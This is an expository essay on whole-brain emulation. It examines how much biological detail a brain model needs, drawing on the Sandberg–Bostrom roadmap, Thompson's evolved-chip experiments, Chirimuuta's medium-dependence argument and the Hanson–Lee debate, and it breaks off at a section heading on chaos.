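# Whole-brain emulation: how much evolved detail it needs and whether digital hardware can run it in real time

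## What brain emulation is and what it assumes

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer runs a model of one particular brain. The model would be built from a detailed scan of that brain and would have to be faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. In science fiction this is called "uploading". The usual technical reference is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It defines the terms, lists the technologies required and sets out what would have to be true for the project to work. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) kept those definitions in their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and found meaningful progress only in small animals such as worms, fish larvae and fruit flies.

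Whether whole-brain emulation is feasible depends largely on two disputed questions. The first is whether the model must include every physical feature that evolution built into neurons or only a small selection. The second is whether digital hardware can run the required model as fast as a living brain. The answer to the second depends on the first, because a more detailed model has more parts to update and needs shorter time steps.

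### The parts of a brain

Neurons carry most of the signalling in a brain. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of fine branches (the dendrites) that collect incoming signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. The neuron's outer membrane has a voltage across it because the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) differ between the inside and the outside. Ion channels are proteins that act as gates in the membrane. When they open, particular ions flow through and the voltage changes. Once the voltage passes a threshold, channels open in a chain reaction, and an electrical pulse called a spike, which lasts about a millisecond, travels down the axon.

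A synapse is the junction where an axon meets the next neuron. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and most neuroscientists think this is a large part of how brains learn. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once and for longer than a single spike lasts. Glia, the brain's other main kind of cell, insulate axons, nourish neurons and clear away used neurotransmitter. How much they contribute to computation is still an open question.

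The variety of these parts adds to the difficulty. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and the list was still growing. They judged that a model would probably need to include all the modulatory interactions. The voltage-gated ion channel superfamily has at least 143 genes, and combinations of channel parts could increase the number of variants at least tenfold.

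The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues use this figure, and place about 16 billion of the neurons in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. But *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the figure to a 2009 study of four male brains, a sample that puts the mean somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. This uncertainty hardly matters for emulation, because a third more neurons makes the job only about a third larger, while a finer level of detail can make it larger by orders of magnitude.

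The human brain has fewer than 100 billion glia, according to von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*. That is less than one per neuron, rather than the ten long claimed. A later review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, gives 84 billion for all non-neuronal cells. Synapse counts are less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues report 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, with a better estimate of 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, for the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex). Dividing the neocortical estimate by 16 billion neurons gives roughly 10,000 synapses each; *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000. Neurons recorded in human cortex and hippocampus often average only 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, and some cortical neurons reach perhaps 10 to 20 during a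 task.

### From tissue to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Technicians would chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show single synapses; the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses, identify its type and estimate parameters such as the strength of each synapse. The resulting map of neurons and the synapses between them is called a connectome. Equations for how neurons and synapses behave would turn the connectome and the estimated parameters into a model. A computer would run the model together with a simulated or robotic body, which would provide sensory input and carry out movements. Zanichelli and colleagues would also record activity in living brains, because electron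 microscope images contain little information about the molecules that set a synapse's strength or a neuron's readiness to fire.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. An emulator for an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and how its processor changes them, so that old programs run as they used to, but it does not model the electronics of individual components. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. They use "simulation" for a model that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that reproduces, at some suitable level of description, the internal causal dynamics that produce the outward behaviour.

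They define this formally in a footnote. A system has a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the system if, with the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so a model with the wrong F is not an emulation even if G is chosen to make the outputs match.

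Taken strictly, this definition rules out brain emulation. As few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and no model would track its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer version. Brains work despite being noisy, and if a model's errors are smaller than that noise, its run is practically indistinguishable from one of the courses the original might have taken. An emulation has to keep its errors below this noise floor, which is the variation a brain shows between repeats of the same situation, but it does not have to predict what the person would actually have said.

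Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different systems could have produced the same pages.

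In ordinary use, "simulation" also covers any computer run of a brain model, and most large neuroscience projects use it that way. "Whole brain" is an equally loose term, and Zanichelli and colleagues reserve it for models that include at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. They also set a minimum standard for a model to count as an emulation, and warn that a model could meet it and still be inaccurate.

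How much detail an emulation needs depends on which properties of the brain count as relevant, and people disagree about that. For example, a model can reproduce the dynamics of spikes exactly but get the ion channels wrong. It is an emulation only if the ion channels don't matter.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom organised the disagreement by adapting a scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala had introduced at the workshop. Each level from 4 to 8 adds detail to the one before it, and the last three levels extend to the arrangement and behaviour of single molecules.

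| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, firing properties, changing synapses |
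| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
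| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The step from level 4 to level 5 comes up constantly in the debate. Level 4 models mostly use point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without spatial structure. Level 5 models are usually compartment models, which divide each neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels.

The computing power required rises steeply further down the table, and Sandberg and Bostrom think level 11 may be fundamentally out of reach. The lower levels require less understanding, however, because the mechanics of molecules is well known and the function of a brain region mostly is not. The data required also change, from a small amount of very complex information at the top to an enormous amount of simple information, such as the types and positions of molecules, at the bottom.

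An informal poll at the workshop produced an apparent consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about higher-level, less detailed models. Two others suggested that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first, although most of a mature emulation could then run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain required at least level 4, and that the contributions of ion channels, internal chemical messengers and random synaptic release probably called for level 6 or finer. The poll explains why Sandberg and Bostrom planned around levels 4 to 6, but it recorded only the opinions of people interested enough in emulation to attend and is not evidence that those levels suffice. The roadmap's acknowledgements name only thirteen participants, so four dissenters are a significant share. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question of which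 biological details are necessary unresolved, and say that only modelling and experiment together can answer it.

The first emulation might also need more detail than later ones, because nobody can find out which parts are safe to leave out until there is a working system to experiment on.

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements of brain emulation from least to most ambitious. The first three are a list of parts, a complete scan and a database that combines the two. Next comes a model that produces basic brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain's activity more closely than any other brain's, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. The most ambitious achievements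 are filling a human social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original.

The disputes over detail and speed concern the species generic and individual criteria, which are whether the model acts and learns as a member of the species would, and as the particular individual being emulated would. These disputes can be discussed without addressing consciousness, which the roadmap also sets aside. It notes that the criteria about behaviour need no strong metaphysical assumptions, whereas claiming that an emulation is conscious requires at least the premise that different physical systems can have the same mental states.

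### The assumptions

Apart from philosophical premises, Sandberg and Bostrom list six assumptions. The first is computability, meaning that a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, could compute everything the brain does that affects behaviour. The physical Church-Turing thesis supports this assumption. It holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical process computes.

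Even if the thesis is true, it does not show how fast an emulation could run. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and can take any number of steps, and the thesis sets no limit on how long those steps take. A program that needed a thousand years to simulate one second of brain activity would still satisfy it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that computability does not show that the computation is feasible.

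Another assumption, called "non-organicism", is that nobody has to understand the brain as a whole to emulate it. The builders need only the parts and the rules by which they affect one another. For example, if rhythmic activity across many neurons matters for perception and arises from the properties of those neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it is for. A related assumption, component tractability, is that scientists can understand the parts at the lowest modelled level well enough to simulate them accurately. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons lists what any viable emulation must contain: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with that activity. He adds that no existing model has them all.

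Brain-centredness is the assumption that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not of the whole body. The spinal cord may be one of those parts, because learning occurs among its neurons and a model without the original cord would lose some learned control of movement. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a brain emulation attached to a generic cord might need months of subjective time to adapt. Including the original cord would add almost nothing to the computing load, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

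The remaining two, scale separation and simulation tractability, are the ones in dispute. Scale separation is the condition in which the large-scale behaviour of a system can be predicted without tracking its small-scale parts one by one. It occurs when the processes at the two scales differ enough in size, energy or speed to become uncoupled. In a laser, huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, yet a model that contains only the growth and decay of the beam's modes predicts the beam accurately. Turbulent fluid is the opposite case: small eddies feed into large ones, and on Sandberg and Bostrom's account no large-scale prediction is possible without simulating the entire small scale. (Engineers do estimate averages of turbulent flow with fitted approximations, but that is simulation in the sense above.)

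It is unclear which of the two a brain resembles. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom see several places where a cut-off might lie. A simple rule for a synapse's effect might replace its detailed chemistry, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that groups of neurons could be modelled in place of single ones. They accept that emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off at any scale.

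That outcome is improbable taken literally, since they also regard the atomic scale as a likely cut-off. The dispute is about whether there is a cut-off high enough to be useful. A cut-off is useful only if people can build a computer that runs the model at that level, a requirement called simulation tractability. If the only cut-off were at the level of atoms, scale separation would hold, but tractability would almost certainly fail.

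Real-time speed is a stricter requirement than simulation tractability as the roadmap words it, and the roadmap's definition of emulation allows for a difference in speed. A slow emulation could therefore still count as a success by the roadmap's criteria. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than the brain if computing power is the bottleneck, which would limit their ability to deal with the physical world as it happens.

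## The case that every evolved detail may matter

One of the main objections to brain emulation is based on the fact that the brain evolved. A designer would have had reasons to keep information processing separate from the chemistry that carries it out, but natural selection may not have produced that separation. If it didn't, scale separation may fail at every level of detail a computer could handle, so that a model at any of those levels could not safely ignore the finer detail below it.

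### Three meanings of "evolutionary detail"

People who say that an emulation must include the details of evolution can mean at least three things. They may mean physical features of the finished brain, such as its ion channels, glia and protein positions. They may mean the genome and the process of growth that turned one cell into a brain. Or they may mean the history of selection across many ancestors and environments, which made some genes common and eliminated others.

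Copying a finished brain requires only its physical features, because what a brain does next depends only on its present state and its inputs. Two physically identical brains would behave alike, apart from noise, even if one had evolved and the other had formed by chance. Growth and selection matter only through the effects they have left in the tissue, which a good enough scan could detect. Emulation therefore doesn't require rerunning the evolution of the vertebrates, which nobody could do.

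Genes are a partial exception, since neurons in an adult brain keep switching genes on and off, and some forms of learning depend on this. But this gene activity is a physical feature of the finished brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom's scale includes it at level 7. Only an emulation that started from an embryo or an infant would need a full model of growth. The history of selection is still useful as evidence because it might show which features of the brain are likely to matter, and the objection depends on an inference of this kind.

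### The argument from design and selection

In numbered form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Engineers keep a machine's logic apart from its physics, because otherwise they could not understand what they were building.
2. Natural selection works without understanding. It keeps any inherited variation that helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever physical effect the benefit comes through.
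3. So no level of the brain need be free of influence from the levels below it.
4. A model that omits something that influences the brain's behaviour will sooner or later behave differently from the brain.
5. So nobody can assume in advance that a detail is safe to leave out.

Adrian Thompson, who worked on evolved electronics at the University of Sussex, explains the first premise in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). To make full use of a chip's physics, he writes, a designer would have to consider coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at every stage of the design. This is impractical, so engineers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and treat each part as a unit in a larger design. Digital electronics relies heavily on such restrictions. The voltage at a transistor can take any value in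 a range, but the design rules give each component time to settle near one end of the range or the other, so the designer can think only about zeros and ones. As a result, conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits, as Thompson et al. note in *Explorations in design space* (1999).

Step 3 removes one reason for expecting a clean cut-off, but it does not show that there isn't one. That stronger conclusion also requires that selection actually used low-level effects on a large scale, and that no simpler description can replace them. The best-known evidence that a selective process will use such effects comes from an experiment Thompson ran on a computer chip.

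### Thompson's evolved circuit

The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a type of chip whose components software can rewire. It had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could carry out a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. The circuit's genome was a string of 1,800 bits that determined what every cell did and which neighbours it took signals from.

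The circuit had to tell two tones apart. It received a square wave at either 1 or 10 kilohertz and had to hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this trivial, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passed a signal on within a few nanoseconds, while an input cycle lasted about 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task impossible.

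Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were bred from parents chosen with a bias towards high scorers, with an average of 2.7 random mutations each. The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whichever tone it received. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson ended the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

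To find out which cells the circuit needed, he then searched for the largest set he could fix at constant values without harming performance. Only 32 cells remained, and some of these had no connecting path to the output. Fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner did slight damage, such as stray pulses or a short delay, but fixing another in the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, even though no other cell used its result. Two working connections did pass through that cell, however. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which digital designers take care to make irrelevant.

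The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During evolution the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C, the output flickered during one of the tones, and when he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered during the other. The circuit could keep time only by the natural speed of its components, which varies with temperature.

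Thompson also loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The string that had performed best in the original region scored about 7 per cent lower in the new one. Another string came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. Moving the circuit therefore did not require repeating the 5,000 generations, but the 1,800-bit genome was not quite enough to reproduce its performance, because the circuit also depended on the particular silicon it ran on.

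Later probing explained some of this. The unconnected cells lay beside wires whose signal delays were critical, and changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. How the circuit measured time remained unclear. Whenever the input went high, all measurable activity died away within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output correctly reflected how long the pulse had lasted. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy made of separate components could do the task. The best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

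The result is mixed as a test of emulation. A model at the level of logic gates was too coarse, as the argument predicts, but a single number, the delay on a wire, could represent the influence of the unconnected cells. If the guess about capacitance is right, a circuit model could include capacitance too, once somebody had measured it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a working model of the chip would have to track its atoms.

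### How far the chip resembles a brain

Thompson's circuit evolved on one chip, in one laboratory, over a range of about 10 degrees. It could use anything that stayed constant under those conditions, including the chip's accidental features. Genes, by contrast, have to build brains that keep working through fever, hunger and old age. They also have to do this in many bodies, each with its own small irregularities, so a gene that relied on an irregularity in one body would be useless in others.

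Experiments on other chips confirm that the range of test conditions makes a large difference. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues (2020) used a chip with a 16 by 16 array of configurable transistors to evolve circuits that steered a small robot around obstacles. In ten runs they evolved controllers on the top half of the chip, and every one failed when moved to the bottom half. In the example they show, the robot spun on the spot. In another ten runs they switched candidates at random between the two halves during evolution, and every run produced a controller that worked on both. They had only one chip, so they could not test whether these controllers would work on another.

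A circuit evolved on one chip can fail completely on another. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three more chips of the same model (*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, 2021 preprint). Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the signal stopped, and the circuit behaved normally again once the chip cooled. Nominally identical chips already differ a good deal. A simple oscillator the team designed by hand ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz on four of them.

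Thompson had foreseen the problem and proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried a version of this with an apparatus called the Evolvatron. He let the tone circuits evolve further on five chips held near the limits of the permitted conditions, and some robustness appeared in four of the five cases. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, also varied the conditions during evolution and added an optional 6-megahertz clock signal. The resulting circuit used the clock, and an ordinary digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly.

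That result counts against the argument. The set-up did not require the circuit to follow the rules of digital design or to be understandable to an engineer, yet selection under varied conditions still produced a circuit whose logic could be separated from its physics. However, this is only one circuit, and it had a clock, which has no obvious equivalent in the brain.

Evolving under varied conditions also removes dependence only on the things that vary. A protein's shape and the molecules it binds to are much the same in every body that carries the gene, so a brain can evolve to depend on them as safely as on spikes. In the robot experiments, Garvie and colleagues found that evolution failed every time they bypassed the transistors or replaced them with simulated switches that had no dynamics of their own. A simulated neural network of eleven units did learn to avoid obstacles in all ten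 runs, so the task did not require transistors. But the network solved the problem in a different way, so in the terms used for brains, it matched the controllers' behaviour without emulating any of them.

A brain may be closer to Thompson's original chip in one respect. Learning happens within a single brain, so it could tune synapses to the quirks of the individual cells they connect, much as evolution tuned his circuit to one corner of one chip. A model built from average human neurons would lose that tuning. This matters mainly for emulating a particular individual, which would take more measurements of that individual's brain but not necessarily a finer level of detail.

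### The argument from scarce resources

The argument so far is only that selection did not work against the use of low-level physics. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that selection strongly favoured its use. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) first defines a system as practically medium independent if some formal description of it can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material and also accounts for everything the system is known to be able to do. Otherwise, the system is practically medium dependent. "Feasibly" means with resources that people could reasonably expect to have, so a description that is computable but needs a data centre the size of a continent does not qualify.

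She illustrates the argument with a forearm used for signalling. The arm carries one bit if only two positions count. Counting every distinguishable angle lets it carry far more, but makes the signals easier to misread. This richer code uses more of the arm's physical properties, which also makes it harder to transfer to another object. Digital computers instead ignore most of their components' physical properties and use extra resources, for cooling for example, to stop those properties from interfering. This makes them precise and keeps their software independent of the details of the machine.

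Brains had to be efficient because neurons take a lot of resources to build and maintain. Chirimuuta cites Sterling and Laughlin's *Principles of Neural Design* for the view that most signalling in the brain uses local chemical reactions, which need little energy, while spikes, which need more, carry signals that must travel far and arrive at a precise time. Many of the chemical pathways closely resemble those of ordinary metabolism, which suggests that they evolved from machinery cells already had. If the fine physical details of this machinery didn't affect function, much of the tissue's capacity for information would go unused. Chirimuuta argues that such a wasteful brain could not have evolved, and that the brain is therefore practically medium dependent. She concludes that a human-like artificial intelligence that copies the brain's algorithms on digital hardware is not feasible. The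 same reasoning would rule out whole-brain emulation on such hardware.

Chirimuuta's claim about efficiency is plausible, and it requires only that a digital style of processing would have been far worse, not that brains are optimal. Her step from efficiency to irreducible detail is weaker, because a device can exploit a physical property that a model can describe very briefly. Some mechanical computers calculated integrals with a rotating disc, and a short equation captures what the disc contributes. She herself counts most analogue computers as practically medium independent, because a rigid plastic disc would work as well as a metal one. If those machines can use physics efficiently and still have a simple description, the same might be true of neurons.

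An emulation could use thousands of times as much energy as a brain and still run. Chirimuuta infers that adding realistic chemistry to a model with billions of neurons would make it impossible to run, but offers no calculation. She leaves it to future work to establish whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something closer to a physical limit.

Both versions of the argument depend mainly on a strong reading of the second premise, that selection used whatever physical effects were available and did not favor shielding the brain's signals from them. Chirimuuta concedes part of the opposing case when she accepts that noise limits how much physics a brain can exploit, since cells have to prevent electrical cross-talk and unwanted chemical reactions. A defender of emulation could reject the premise without claiming that brains are digital. The defender would have to show that shielding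 helped animals survive, for instance because neurons have to keep working while their temperature changes and their proteins wear out and get replaced, and that a manageable number of measurable quantities can summarize the effects that shielding doesn't block. The economist Robin Hanson takes this route, arguing that a system for processing signals has to keep them largely independent of everything else inside it.

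### Three conditions for a software level

If such shielding exists, the brain has something like a software level, a description that could run on other hardware without the details beneath it. Consciousness aside, this level would have to meet three conditions.

- **Simplicity.** A conventional computer that fits on Earth can run the description as fast as a living brain.
- **Causal closure.** Scale separation holds at this level, so the description's present state and the inputs are enough to predict its next state.
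- **Completeness.** The description includes everything that makes a difference to the functions of interest, such as perception, behaviour, memory and learning.

A model can easily meet one of these requirements at the expense of another. A model that contained only spikes might be simple enough, but spikes also depend on chemistry, including ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Outside the cell, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire. Inside the cell, it is the raw material for a messenger molecule that can change a neuron's response in less than a second. A modeller who adds ATP to restore closure then has to account for what controls ATP, which includes still more chemistry. Chirimuuta thinks that existing networks of point neurons are feasible to run but leave out too much, while a molecular description might be complete but would need far too much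 computation. She accepts that neuroscientists have not settled whether something in between would do, and mentions a drastically simplified model of visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

An emulation does not need strict causal closure, however. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, errors below the noise floor are acceptable. A model can represent a low-level influence that fluctuates at random as noise of the right size, and one that changes slowly as an average or an adjustable parameter. A failure of closure matters only if an influence changes what the brain does and no such summary can capture it.

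A long list of molecules that affect firing therefore doesn't show that an emulation must model them all. Fluctuations in ATP might carry information the brain uses, or they might be a source of error the brain tolerates, in which case a model without them would lose nothing. Researchers could test this by replacing the fluctuations with their average, in a model or in living tissue, and checking whether the neurons still do their job.

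## The case that brain signals can be separated from the rest of the biology

Hanson made his argument in January 2011, in an exchange of blog posts with the technology writer Timothy B. Lee. Hanson had predicted on a podcast that within a few decades people would scan human brains and run them on computers. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, answered that Hanson was treating the brain as if it were a computer. One computer can emulate another because the original's designers specified which details matter, so a programmer can safely ignore the rest. The brain has no such specification, so a modeller has to guess which details matter, and some guesses will be wrong.

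Lee compared the result to a weather forecast. Weather models leave out small details, the resulting errors grow, and after a week or two the forecast is worthless. He expected the small errors in model neurons to "snowball" in the same way.

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that weather is the wrong comparison because it has no function.

### Why a signal processor needs shielding

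Hanson uses "signal processor" to mean a system designed to keep some intended relation between particular inputs and outputs. An ear, for example, has to turn the same sound into much the same nerve signals today as it did yesterday. But an ear's physical state can vary in far more ways than its signals use, since its temperature and blood supply change and its molecules move about. If all of this could freely affect the signals, the ear could not respond consistently to the same sound. So any working signal processor must keep its input, output and internal channels largely independent of everything else inside it.

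Brains have been under heavy selection to process signals for millions of years, so Hanson expects their signal processing to be independent of the rest of their biology. If he is right, emulating a brain would require identifying only the variables that carry signals in each part and the rule by which that part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Weather systems, by contrast, have not undergone natural selection, so nothing has insulated the large ones from small disturbances.

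Hanson can accept that selection keeps any useful variation, whatever its physical basis, because reliability is itself useful. An animal that misjudged distances whenever its blood sugar fell would not survive long. However, shielding signals from such influences uses scarce energy and materials, as Chirimuuta stresses. Hanson says a signal processor has to minimise unwanted influences, but it seems more likely that selection reduced them only until further reduction was not worth the energy and materials.

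Bryan Caplan, another economist, dismissed Hanson's theories of the mind as "eccentric tautologies" in a post for Econlib (2012). The charge has some force. If a signal is whatever affects what the brain does, then the signals are enough by definition, but the definition doesn't limit how many there are. Hanson admits that nobody knows the number, and is confident only that it is vastly smaller than the number of ways a brain can vary physically. It could still be very large. A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms, so even one signal variable per billion atoms would make 10^17 variables, at least a hundred times the number of synapses.

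A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the brain does more than process signals, and that evolution can produce only designs close to existing ones. Probably no part of the brain is a pure signal processor, and the other processes may be essential to how it works. The physicist Richard Jones similarly argued that a brain has no clean layer separating the digital from the physical because nobody designed one. Hanson replied in a later post, *Reply to Jones on Ems*, that evolved bodies do use standard parts, such as one main blood system that carries nearly everything. He added that models of lungs and bones don't have to include molecules, even though the working parts of those organs are molecules too. This is a fair reply to the general claim, but it is not obvious that a neuron's job could be described by a few quantities, as a lung's can be by measures such as how fast oxygen enters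 the blood.

### Ears, drugs and blows to the head

Hanson's main evidence is the artificial ear, which about 200,000 people had when he wrote. The device picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the auditory nerve, without modeling the ear's fluids, membranes or cells. Hanson accepts that someone with one natural and one artificial ear could probably tell them apart, but the artificial one does most of the same practical jobs. He expected artificial eyes to show the same thing soon.

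Lee (2011) objected in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that nobody had made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one and copying it. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they could design a quite different device to do what an ear does. Nobody can do this for a brain, because nobody knows in any detail what its parts are supposed to do. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, an artificial ear is a simulation of an ear, not an emulation.

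The ear is still evidence for the narrower claim that an organ's biology can be far more complicated than the signals it passes on. But ears and eyes are at the edge of the nervous system, where researchers can measure what goes in and know roughly what should come out. A neuron deep in the cortex gets its thousands of inputs from other neurons, and researchers have a much harder time telling which features of those inputs matter. Hanson replied to Lee that builders need only a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell, and that good models of some types already exist.

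He also points out that brains keep working when disturbed. A blow to the head shakes the whole brain, and some drugs flood it with molecules designed to interfere with neurotransmitters, yet people on moderate doses can still do most jobs. Brains could not do this if they needed every molecule in a precise place.

A model may need to include molecular detail even though the brain can recover from disturbances. A disturbed brain still has whatever pumps, enzymes and feedback loops return it to normal, and a simplified model may lack them. Some chemical variables also clearly affect the signals, since a small dose of an anaesthetic can abolish consciousness, so a model has to represent those variables or their effects.

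Hanson can settle for loose evidence because he only wants machines that could replace human workers in most of the economy, and he thinks the equivalent of a mildly drugged person would be good enough. An emulation that had to keep a particular person's memories and skills would have much less room for error.

### What selection cannot rely on

Another argument for the same conclusion is based on noise. Just as genes cannot usefully rely on the irregularities of one body, they cannot rely on a feature that varies unpredictably from moment to moment. Brains that depend on such a feature will keep failing, so selection will act against them.

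Much of the brain's fine detail is unpredictable. Ion channels open and close at random. The probability that a synapse releases neurotransmitter when a spike arrives is typically between 0.1 and 0.9 (Feng and Du, 2026, *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits*), and responses to identical stimuli can differ by a factor of two or more. Heat also disrupts delicate quantum states. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that these states would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons normally act, although supporters of quantum theories of the mind argue that something might protect them.

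Nick Jakobi, who like Thompson worked at the University of Sussex, used the same reasoning to design robots in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). He wanted to evolve controllers in simulation, because testing hundreds of thousands of them on a real robot would take too long. But controllers could come to depend on quirks of the simulation and then fail in reality. He accepted that his simulation would be wrong in places, worked out where, and randomly varied those aspects from trial to trial. A controller that relied on any of them would do well in some trials and badly in others, so only controllers that ignored them would score well consistently. He also slightly varied the aspects he had modelled on reality, so that controllers had to tolerate small inaccuracies.

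The robot was a disc less than 6 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side when it reached a T-junction. The simulation had only about 300 lines of code and did not contain a T-junction. When the virtual robot had gone far enough down one straight corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind it where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The simulation also varied the width and length of the corridors, the length of the lit section and the robot's starting angle.

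The controllers were neural networks of ten units, and good ones evolved within about 1,000 generations. This took four hours on a workstation, whereas running all the trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then loaded one controller onto a real robot and tested it in mazes of three widths. The robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials, including 20 in corridors 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

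So selection under unpredictable variation can produce a controller that is unaffected by whatever varies. Jakobi's experiment is less direct evidence about brains, because although he varied the robot's movement, sensors and surroundings, the controllers were networks of simple mathematical units and had a software level from the start. Testing whether selection can create such a level requires evolving circuits in a physical material, as Thompson did with his chips.

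Jakobi also describes an exception. In earlier experiments, he and his colleagues used a simulation that was noisier than the real robot. The controllers evolved to use the extra noise, and they failed badly on the real robot. The individual fluctuations were unpredictable, but the noise was always there, so selection could exploit it. So a brain model doesn't have to reproduce each fluctuation, but it may still need the right overall level of noise.

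### Chaos

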